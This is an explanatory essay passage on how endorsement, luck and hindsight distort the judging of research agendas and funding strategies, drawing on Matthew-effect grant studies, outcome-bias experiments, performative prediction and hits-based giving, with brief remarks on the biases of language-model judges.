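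In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success, such as a donation, on four websites: the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia, and the petition site Change.org. Early success tended to bring more success, but a larger gift did not bring proportionally more. According to University College London's account of the work, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), help had much more effect on those who started with very little.

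The petition experiment found no significant effect across 200 petitions, which may have been too few to detect one. van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 petitions that were much more alike, and found that more people signed when the experimenters had added more signatures.

Choosing music is a closer parallel to choosing research agendas, because songs differ in quality. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people download songs by unknown bands. Only some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made hits harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

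In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts went further by inverting the popularity ranking they showed listeners, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. They then tracked what 12,207 people downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

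If research works the same way, endorsement matters most for agendas of middling merit, which judges probably find hardest to rank. One weakness of the comparison is that judging an agenda takes much longer than the three minutes a listener needs to judge a song. Good agendas may therefore recover from a bad ranking much more slowly than good songs do.

### Dutch researchers just above and below the line

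*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) provides the best evidence from science. It studies the Dutch Veni grant, which gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. The funder scores applicants and pays everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly identical scores, so which of them win is close to chance. If their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

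Bol and colleagues compared applicants one or two places above the line with those one or two places below it:

| Later result | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the first grant. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. Later committees were therefore probably not rewarding better research funded by the first grant. They may have been rewarding the first grant itself, although it may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

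Some of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. Dividing the figures in the table shows that, among applicants for a mid-career grant, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers got one. On these figures, the difference in application rates accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap in mid-career grants.

The effect looks weaker elsewhere. In pooled records from six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of funded applicants near the funding line later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of unfunded applicants near the line. Earlier funding made people more likely to apply again but did not raise their review scores. A research agenda whose supporters give up after one rejection may therefore disappear even if later reviewers would have judged it fairly.

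### What the grants did not change

Other threshold studies measure researchers' output. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes a study by Jacob and Lefgren (2011), who applied the same kind of design to all standard research and training grant proposals submitted to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000. They found that winning a grant had only a small effect on later publications. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the number of articles or citations in Russian medicine, and reports that estimates of grant effects vary considerably between studies. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), a British study, found that grant winners later raised more research income but did no better on other academic measures, except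 that women who won grants gained more citations than women who didn't.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different kinds of success. Winning a grant helped Dutch researchers get funding and professorships but did not noticeably increase their publications. In the model, backing has a large effect on e if success means later funding or popularity, and a small effect if success means papers. A laboratory that judges its past choices by the funding they later attracted would therefore see much more false confirmation than one that counts findings. Citations, which some developers might use as a reward, depend on both the work and its reputation.

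Backing may still be important for research directions, even though the effects on publications are small. Rejected applicants, like the losers of a funding lottery, may have found money elsewhere. Threshold studies also cover only applicants near the funding cutoff, most of whom will continue as researchers either way. An agenda that gets forty engineers differs much more from one that gets none than a funded applicant near the cutoff differs from a rejected one.

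### How light water won

Reactor design shows the effect of backing on that scale. The US Navy adopted reactors cooled by ordinary "light" water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing them. This gave light water a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power emerged. It was entrenched by the time other designs were ready, and it still dominates.

Economists call this lock-in, and it can happen whenever a technology improves with use. Suppose designs A and B both cost 100 units at first, and each doubling of experience cuts the cost of A by 20% and the cost of B by 30%. After three doublings, A costs 51. If nobody has built B, it still costs 100, although with the same experience it would have cost 34. Every buyer therefore sensibly chooses A and adds to its lead.

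Design A is now the cheaper of the two, but that doesn't show that choosing it was right in the first place. Each purchase after the first few was reasonable, so reviewing those purchases one at a time would find no error.

Light water may not be a case of the worse technology winning. Many economists and engineers consider it inferior to other designs, but that judgment is also counterfactual. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors, and Canada built heavy-water ones, so the alternatives did get a trial, though a smaller one than light water. Their problems might or might not have disappeared with more experience.

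### Forecasts that make themselves true

Machine-learning researchers study a general version of this problem, called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a predictor. Let D(θ) be the pattern of outcomes that results when people act on predictor θ.

- θ is performatively stable if no other predictor would have a lower average error on D(θ), the outcomes that θ itself brought about.
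- θ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when every predictor is scored on the outcomes that it would bring about itself.

A laboratory that has made enough decisions can check stability from its own records, but to check optimality it would have to know what would have happened under a different predictor. For this reason, *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement".

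Suppose again that X and Y have merits of 25% and 50%, and that the laboratory backs whichever agenda its forecaster rates higher. One forecaster gives X a 20% chance of success and Y a 10% chance, so the laboratory backs X. Another gives Y a 40% chance and X a 5% chance, so the laboratory backs Y. Over many such decisions, both forecasters prove exactly right. Both are stable, and neither will find a mistake in their own record, but the second forecaster leads to 45 successes per 100 decisions and the first to only 30.

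Performative optimality doesn't fix this, because it measures how accurate the forecasts are, not how much good they do. A common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an event has probability p and the forecaster says p, the average squared error is p(1 − p). The first forecaster's errors on the two predictions are 0.16 and 0.09, or 0.25 in total. The second forecaster's are 0.24 and about 0.05, or 0.29 in total. The first forecaster is more accurate because failure is easier to predict, so a laboratory that rewarded accuracy would prefer the forecaster whose predictions led it to fund the worse agenda.

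Retraining on new results may not help either. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that search for a stable predictor choose the one with the highest average error on the outcomes it brings about. That predictor looks fine on its own data because the data doesn't include the outcomes a different predictor would have produced.

### Learning from failures with plenty of money

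If backing makes success likely, a failure despite heavy backing is more informative than a success. Suppose an observer considers an agenda equally likely to be promising or unpromising, and knows how often each kind succeeds:

| | Promising agendas succeed | Unpromising agendas succeed | Chance it was promising, after a success | Chance it was promising, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy backing | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
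| Light backing | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

With heavy backing, a success raises the observer's estimate from 50% to 60%, but a failure lowers it to 20%. With light backing, a success moves the estimate more than a failure does.

This asymmetry holds only if backing usually leads to success. Many research directions are long shots even with plenty of money. In the earlier example with hit rates of 10% and 5%, a failure lowered the observer's estimate only from 50% to 49%.

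An agenda may also fail because of its backing. A laboratory that hires forty people in three months may manage them badly, and a different leader might have succeeded with ten. People who have committed a lot to an agenda also have reasons to extend the deadline or redefine the goal, so some failures are never recorded as such. Writing down a standard at the start helps, especially one that money and attention can't easily satisfy, such as "a working treatment by year ten" rather than "an influential research programme".

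### Endorsements that defeat themselves

Endorsement can also make an assessment look worse than it was. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks too pessimistic because the measures worked.

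The same can happen to a debater who argues against an agenda. Suppose the debater for Y warns that X will fail because there isn't enough data. The laboratory chooses X anyway, pays for more data because of the warning, and succeeds. The debater's objection may have been the most useful contribution to the debate, even though its forecast was wrong.

Praise can defeat itself by attracting a crowd. In the earlier example of rival discoverers, a laboratory gained about 910 units by choosing Y, which few others were working on, and about 770 by choosing the more valuable X. Suppose the laboratory announces its choice, and other groups move into Y until their chance of making its discoveries rises from 2.5% to 10% a year. The laboratory's own work on Y then gains only about 385 units, so Y is no longer the better choice. (The announcement might still deserve some credit for what the other groups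 find.)

Crowding can also hurt the field while making the endorsed agenda look better. In the earlier example, ten laboratories had a 65% chance between them of solving a problem. If ten more work on a second, equally valuable problem with the same chance of success, the expected number of problems solved is 1.3. If all twenty then work on the endorsed problem, its chance of being solved rises to 88%, and whoever endorsed it would cite that figure. But the other problem's chance falls to zero, so the expected number solved falls to 0.88.

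### Separating merit from backing

Dividing each agenda's results by its budget overcorrects for the advantage of being backed, because returns to funding diminish. Suppose the backed agenda in the coin-flip example gets ten times as much money as the other and succeeds four times as often. It then looks much worse per euro, even though the two have equal merit. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, found diminishing returns among university researchers in Canada. Impact rose only weakly with funding, and holders of large grants had less impact per dollar.

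A better correction would estimate how much extra resources raise the chance of success. To do this, a funder needs cases in which resources varied for reasons unrelated to merit. It can compare projects just above and just below a funding cutoff, or choose some projects at random. Budgets also leave out other kinds of backing, such as reputation and the willingness of good students to join.

Funders could instead give some low-ranked proposals the same support as their favourites. If a judge prefers X to Y, but X would succeed 20% of the time with full support and Y 40%, then fully backing both would reveal the judge's error after enough decisions. The funder would have to keep the rankings secret, since talented people might avoid a project they knew had ranked near the bottom. It would also have to accept that many of the low-ranked projects really are worse.

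Bol and colleagues suggest that funders stop showing reviewers an applicant's previous awards, and tell applicants who narrowly missed funding how close they came. Both changes might weaken the Matthew effect. Data from six funders suggest that the effect works mainly through who applies. If so, telling applicants how close they came is likely to weaken it more than hiding previous awards.

A laboratory testing an AI judge could also ask it about choices that other organisations are about to make, and keep its verdicts secret until the results arrive so that they can't affect the outcomes. But an AI system that learned from scientific papers and funding announcements may share funders' opinions, in which case its favourites would get extra backing anyway. Cases in which the judge disagreed with the funders are more useful. If the agendas it preferred did well on small budgets, their success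 would be hard to attribute to endorsement.

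## Judging a decision by its result

Even when endorsement did not contribute to a success, luck may have contributed a lot. A laboratory can fail after a good choice or succeed after a bad one, so its results are a poor guide to the quality of its choices.

In the earlier example, a good chooser's picks succeed 10% of the time and an ordinary chooser's 5%. Suppose each makes 100 decisions, and that all the picks of the first are good choices and all the picks of the second are poor ones:

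| | Agenda succeeds | Agenda fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good choice | 10 | 90 |
| Poor choice | 5 | 95 |

An evaluator who calls every success a good choice and every failure a poor one will judge 105 of the 200 decisions correctly, hardly better than flipping a coin. Of the 95 mistakes, 90 are good choices that failed. The other five, poor choices that succeeded, may do more harm because other laboratories will want to copy them.

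Psychologists distinguish two errors that evaluators make once they know a decision's result. Outcome bias is judging the decision by its result more than is justified by what the result reveals about the decision. For example, an evaluator may remember that agenda X had a 10% chance of success and still call it a bad choice because it failed. Hindsight bias is overestimating how foreseeable the result was, such as by believing that anyone could have predicted the failure.

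### Patients, gambles and decks of cards

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which they gave people all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its result. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On average, the students rated this decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the average gap was 0.70.

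At the end, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successes higher. Four students said they had ignored the outcome, and all four showed the bias.

People might suspect that a physician knows more than the description mentions, so another experiment used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. A man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a guaranteed $200 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, people rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Showing evaluators how a rejected agenda turned out elsewhere could therefore add a second source of bias.

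In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let another student gamble on their behalf. The other student could draw from an ordinary deck or from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, and a red card won $20. In one version, the other student won with the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary one and won again. In another, the student made the same switch but lost both times. The losing student had the better reason to switch, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red ones. But after the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

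*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The average rating of the decision was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

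Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. The difference matters to a funder, which would overrate lucky decision-makers if success raises ratings and punish unlucky ones if failure lowers them.

### Remembering what people expected

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, had students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and give a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others were also told that one of the four outcomes, which varied between students, was the true one. Students who read only the account gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons,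 students gave an outcome a higher average probability when told it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the increase was still 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the probability those people had given it by 8.7 points.

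Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that an agenda failed may decide that a line on page 30 of the proposal should have been decisive.

Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose agenda X had a 10% chance of success and agenda Y a 5% chance, so X was the better choice. If X fails, doubling the odds of failure from 9:1 to 18:1 makes X seem to have had about a 5% chance, the same as Y. The laboratory's choice then looks no better than choosing between them at random, even to an evaluator who tries to consider only the probabilities. If X succeeds, it seems to have had an 18% chance. Fischhoff found smaller effects for likelier outcomes, so the distortion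 after a failure would probably be milder.

The evidence for Fischhoff's result is more mixed than the evidence for outcome bias. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists three replications of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. Other researchers have found hindsight bias with different tasks.

Evaluators can have outcome bias and hindsight bias at once. Baron and Hershey suggested that knowing a result could affect a decision's rating directly, and also by changing how probable the result seems to have been. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two effects are independent. If so, an evaluator who corrects one bias will still have the other.

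### When the result is good evidence

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable, because an evaluator often lacks information that the decision-maker had, and the result can be a clue to it. For example, a director may have known that the lead scientist on agenda X was about to leave. If X collapses, an outsider who knows nothing about the scientist has some reason to suspect that the director ignored a warning. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) criticised research on judging by results for failing to show that such judgments are biased.

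How much an evaluator should learn from one result depends on how much more often good choosers succeed than ordinary ones. In the earlier example, good choosers succeeded twice as often as ordinary ones but failed almost as often, so one success raised the probability that a chooser was good from 50% to 67%, while one failure lowered it only to 49%. It would take about 13 failures to cancel out one success.

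When failure is rare, as with heavily backed agendas, a failure is stronger evidence about the decision-maker than a success is. If a good engineer's bridges fail 1% of the time and a poor engineer's fail 5% of the time, one collapse should raise the evaluator's probability that the engineer is poor from 50% to 83%. Baron and Hershey gave a space shuttle accident as an example of reasonable blame. People used to holding engineers responsible for accidents may therefore blame research managers far too much for failures that even good managers usually have.

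These updates apply when the evaluator knows only the result. An evaluator who knows everything the chooser knew, and agrees that it gave X a 10% chance, learns nothing more about the quality of the decision from X's success or failure. Most evaluators are in between, because they have read the proposal but not heard the conversations around it.

Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. An example of the fallacy is to argue that because good choices tend to succeed and this choice succeeded, it was a good choice. A success raises the probability that the choice was good, but that probability may still be low. If only one chooser in 20 is good, a success raises the probability that this chooser is good from 5% to about 10%.

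As the mystery deck shows, a result can also be evidence about the world instead of the chooser. If X fails, the laboratory may have good reason to expect less from similar agendas, even though choosing X was right at the time.

### The forecaster who called it

A single spectacular success should sometimes lower an evaluator's opinion of the person who predicted it. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability, meaning low average accuracy over many forecasts. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, which describes three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts, the forecasters known for a big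 win against the crowd were the worst over the long term.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a single promising sign predict them often, and are sometimes right.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 agendas will be huge successes. A cautious forecaster predicts huge success for four agendas and is right about two. An excitable forecaster predicts it for 100 and is right about five. The cautious forecaster makes ten mistakes (two false alarms and eight misses), and the excitable one makes 100 (95 false alarms and five misses). If the two types are equally common and a journalist interviews someone about a correct prediction, there is a 71% chance that the person is an excitable forecaster.

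This doesn't contradict the update to 67%, because in that case both choosers picked one agenda per decision, so more successes meant better picks. Here the excitable forecaster has more successes only because they made 25 times as many predictions. The evaluator has to ask how many other agendas the forecaster was enthusiastic about.

But average accuracy may be the wrong standard for research. Suppose backing an agenda costs 1 unit and a huge success is worth 100. A funder who backs every agenda the excitable forecaster recommends gains a net 400 units, compared with 196 for the cautious forecaster's recommendations. A funder who cares more about missing a great agenda than about backing bad ones might sensibly hire the less accurate forecaster.

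### Language models as evaluators

Researchers don't appear to have repeated Baron and Hershey's experiment on language-model judges, although it would be easy to give a model the same proposal and probabilities with different outcomes. The closest finding is about reasoning problems. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias of such judges, meaning that they may ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final answer is correct. A correct answer in mathematics is decent evidence of sound reasoning, but a judge that rated research directions only by their results would mark down most of the good choices.

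Language models also have a form of hindsight because their training text includes accounts written after the event, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out. A model that has read about both a company's loan announcement and the jump in its share price may "predict" the jump from memory. The same could happen if a model were asked whether funding neural networks in 1990 was wise. *HindsightBench* (2026) offers a way to audit models for this problem in decisions set at a particular date. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for several estimates instead of one does not reliably correct biased judgments.

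### Records, blinding and accountability

The simplest remedy is for the laboratory to write down each decision at the time, along with the date, the options it considered, the probability it gave each one, and its reasons. This prevents people from misremembering what they expected. Fischhoff describes a study that asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

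*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* notes that people who misremembered their old estimates also made better new ones. A laboratory that records its estimates can still learn and make better ones, while keeping track of what it used to think.

Records do much less to reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants were shown the probabilities and still let the results affect their ratings of the decisions. A record also can't include an option that nobody considered, and someone who expects their decision to be evaluated may write the record defensively, for example by giving every agenda a "significant" chance of success.

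Hiding the result from evaluators removes both biases, but it also removes the legitimate evidence the result provides. A laboratory can recover most of that evidence by having evaluators rate the decision before they see the result and again afterward. If an evaluator who knows the two hit rates lowers their confidence in a chooser from 50% to 30% after one failure, nearly all of that drop is a mistake, because the failure justified a drop of only one percentage point.

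Blinding works best for obscure decisions, since most experts already know how the famous ones turned out. With a language model, a developer can leave the result out of the prompt, but can't remove what the model learned in training. A model whose training data ended before the result was known would solve this, though it would probably be less capable than the newest one.

The third remedy is to hold people accountable for how they decided rather than for what happened. This removes the penalty for bad luck, and with it a reason to avoid long shots. It also seems to make evaluators less influenced by results. In an experiment on bankruptcy predictions, Fisher et al. found that results affected performance ratings less when evaluators could observe how the person had reached the decision. Brown et al. found a similar reduction for capital spending decisions when the evaluator had been involved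 in the decision process. But such evaluators may have their own reasons to defend the choice.

The drawback of grading the process is that people can learn to look careful. Suppose that 90% of good choosers and 80% of ordinary ones write a thorough memo comparing the options. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is a good chooser, a thorough memo should raise that estimate to only 53%. If the laboratory starts promoting people for thorough memos, everyone will write one, and the evaluator will learn nothing from them.

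Language-model judges may be especially easily swayed by how an answer is presented. *BiasScope* (2026) describes two such biases, one towards answers that look precise or detailed even when the precision is wrong, and one towards answers with explanations that add nothing. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a model judge gave the top rank to the system whose decisions had the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, in long, confident answers. The test covered one task and one family of judges, and the researchers defined the correct decisions themselves.

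An evaluator can make careful work harder to fake by checking specific claims, such as whether the chooser consulted the experts named in the memo, or whether the estimates changed when the evidence did. But the evaluator also has to judge whether the chooser weighed the evidence well, which takes much of the expertise needed to choose the agenda.

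## Portfolios of long shots and the failed bet that was right

A funder can avoid some of the trouble with judging single decisions by expecting most of its choices to fail and hoping that a few huge successes make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), called this "hits-based giving". He wrote in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that the organisation was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. In his example, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

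The argument needs four premises:

- A few projects produce most of the total value.
- Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which projects those will be.
- A funder should care about the total value it produces, however few projects produce it.
- Long shots are worth more on average, per dollar, than the safe projects the funder could support instead.

If all four premises are true, the best portfolio consists mostly of failures. The last premise is easy to overlook. Lottery tickets also have very unequal payoffs and unpredictable winners, but a portfolio of them loses money.

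Karnofsky thinks good long shots are still available mainly because governments have to justify their spending to the public and investors need a profit, so both may pass over early or unpopular work that a philanthropist can support. He also warns that other funders may have turned a project down for good reasons.

### Heavy tails

The tallest person in a group of 1,000 accounts for about 0.1% of the group's total height. If one of the 1,000 is a billionaire, that person may own nearly all of the group's wealth. Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are rare but large enough to dominate the total. Formally, the probability of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value rises.

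Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science and its funding, describes several such patterns. According to Lotka's law, the number of authors who publish n papers is proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, four with five, and one with ten. Ioannidis and colleagues counted 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. The 1% who published every year accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of papers with more than 1,000 citations.

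On those figures, a paper by one of the 1% was about ten times as likely to pass 1,000 citations as any other paper. Part of the gap may come from team size, since a paper with twenty authors is more likely to include one of these scientists than a paper with two.

Citations are an imperfect measure of value, so Karnofsky relies on philanthropic history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. These cases show that enormous successes happen, but a list of winners can't show how often.

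### How well funders can pick

Hits-based funding assumes that reviewers have some idea which projects will succeed, but not enough for a funder to back only the winners and have few failures. If reviewers had no idea, the funder could draw lots. Karnofsky thinks that some risky projects are much more promising than others.

*Does peer review choose the best science?* looked only at grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded, so that funding itself could not explain any difference in results. Proposals with better review scores led to more citations and patents, and a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations. This is some evidence that scores are useful for ranking a large pile of proposals, but a difference of that size is too small to identify the one that will lead to the next contraceptive pill.

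### Twenty bets

Suppose each bet costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 5%, and otherwise pays nothing. Each bet then returns 5 on average, so a funder who makes 20 such bets spends 20 and can expect to get back 100.

The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the funder's hit rate were 10% instead of 5%, the chance would still be 0.90^20, or about 12%.

| Successes in 20 bets | Net result | Probability at a 5% hit rate | Probability at a 10% hit rate |
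|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 36% | 12% |
| 1 | +80 | 38% | 27% |
| 2 | +180 | 19% | 29% |
| 3 or more | +280 or more | 8% | 32% |

All of these bets were right when the funder made them, including those in the 36% of portfolios that produced nothing. Someone who examined one of those portfolios would find 20 failures and no sign that the strategy was good.

The table assumes that the bets are independent, which is often false for a laboratory whose agendas share an assumption. Suppose the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being right, and each bet has a 10% chance of success if it is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each bet still has a 5% chance of success overall, but the chance that all 20 fail is now 56%, because they all fail if the assumption is wrong. To diversify, the laboratory needs agendas that would fail for different reasons.

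### Scientists with room to fail

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested whether scientists produce more hits when their funder tolerates failure. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funded selected biomedical scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. A standard NIH grant paid for a specified project, and a scientist with few results at the end might not get it renewed.

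Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, papers in the top 1% of citations by 96%, and flops by 35%. They counted a paper as a flop if it got fewer citations, adjusted for its age, than anything its author had published before the appointment.

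The increase in flops is hard to explain if HHMI simply picked rising stars. But flops rose by about as much as total output, so an HHMI scientist's average paper was no more likely to flop than before, and it was about 40% more likely to be a hit. This looks less like a gamble than it would from the count of flops alone.

HHMI scientists also had more money and a prestigious title, and the title alone could have attracted citations. Azoulay and colleagues matched the groups on past record, but Nintil notes that their best model of who gets an HHMI appointment explains only 16% of the variation. The comparison is fair if the rest was close to chance, but if HHMI's reviewers saw promise that publication records miss, the scientists they chose might have done better even without the appointment. Nintil also doubts that the benefits would hold if funders extended the scheme to many more scientists,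 which is a reasonable worry because the programme selects so few.

A survey supports the idea that selection explains much of the effect. Myers and Tham (2023) asked American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would change their research, and concluded that grant design has more effect on who seeks the money than on what recipients do with it. People may not know how they would behave with a different grant, and the hypothetical grants did not differ in how the funder responds to failure, which is central to the HHMI scheme. For a funder, though, it may not matter much whether a tolerant scheme makes scientists bolder or attracts bold ones.

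### Comparing strategies when successes are rare

A randomised trial could settle some of this, but Brookings (2023) points out that very few exist on research funding, even though biomedical scientists now run trials on matters such as doctors' working hours. Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, who write about how science is organised, agree that funders should experiment more rigorously, but they ask what rigour means, in a passage quoted in *The experimental research funder's handbook*.

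The question is difficult because a trial may miss the rare successes that make a strategy worthwhile. Suppose each grant under a safe strategy produces 5 units of value. Under a bold strategy, one grant in 1,000 produces 10,000 units and the rest produce nothing, so the average is 10. A funder tries each strategy on 500 grants. There is a 61% chance that the bold grants produce nothing, in which case the funder will conclude that the safe strategy is better. If exactly one succeeds, the bold strategy will seem to produce 20 units per grant, twice its true average, and more successes would inflate the estimate further.

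Because the discoveries that matter most are rare, funders can measure something more common, such as citations, but then they have to assume that the strategy with more highly cited papers also produces more of those discoveries. Azoulay and colleagues, for example, measured papers in the top 1% by citations, which are much more common than discoveries on the scale of the Green Revolution.

*A Vision of Metascience* (Nielsen and Qiu, 2022) suggests that a funder could back the proposals reviewers disagree about most, because a modest chance of an extraordinary success may be better than a high chance of a modest one. In Wang's study of rejected machine-learning papers, those with one enthusiastic reviewer ranked lower in citations than those with high average scores. This seems to count against the proposal, but Wang's main comparison used percentiles. A paper with 10,000 citations may be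 only one percentile above a paper with a few hundred, so a strategy that produced a single enormous hit would gain almost nothing on that measure.

### An excuse for every failure

Critics can object that "hits-based" giving excuses anything, because a funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail can call any failure one of the nine. Karnofsky's other principles make this problem worse, since his funder doesn't require strong evidence before making a grant, defer to experts, or expect to justify every decision fully in writing. Outsiders therefore have little to check before the grant and can learn little from its result.

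Karnofsky accepts that such a funder will often look overconfident and may really be so. He thinks people can tell the difference by whether the funder admits uncertainty, studies the case against its own ideas and behaves honestly. These are good habits, but a bad funder can learn to display them.

The excuse becomes less convincing as failures build up. In the example of 20 bets, a funder breaks even with a hit rate of 1%. The chance that all 20 bets fail is 36% for a funder with a 5% hit rate and 82% for one that only breaks even. After 20 failures, an observer who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that the funder has the 5% hit rate from 50% to 30%, which is a real loss of confidence but far from proof that the funder only breaks even.

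A funder could make the claim testable by stating a hit rate in advance, for example that it expects one grant in 20 to produce a licensed treatment within 15 years. Being "open to" a 90% failure rate only expresses a tolerance, so no result can contradict it. Wildeford (2016) noticed the lack of a forecast within months and, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study of the question. But a cautious funder can name a rate so low that almost no record would refute it, and even an honest forecast of 5% takes a great many bets to check.

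Funders can also define a hit loosely. Nielsen and Qiu criticise a 2018 report in which the European Research Council said that it mostly funded high-risk work and that 79% of its projects had achieved a breakthrough or a major advance. They don't consider this high risk. Both claims could be true, since a project can miss its original goal and still find something important. But a standard that four in five projects can meet won't identify the few that are valuable enough to make up for the rest.

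Nielsen and Qiu propose an independent "failure audit", in which a programme manager loses their job if too few grants fail, for example under 50%. This would catch managers who label safe projects as risky. But a manager could easily pass by funding hopeless projects.

Another reply is to grade the whole portfolio instead of individual grants, since the funder never promised that any particular grant would succeed. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. A funder that only breaks even on average has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 bets, which would make it look as if it had multiplied its money by five or more. One large success can also hide poor choices. If ten of the 20 bets never had a chance, nobody could tell which ten from the portfolio's total return. The funder also has to list the grants in advance, because otherwise it could include a success from the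 previous decade or leave out an embarrassing programme.

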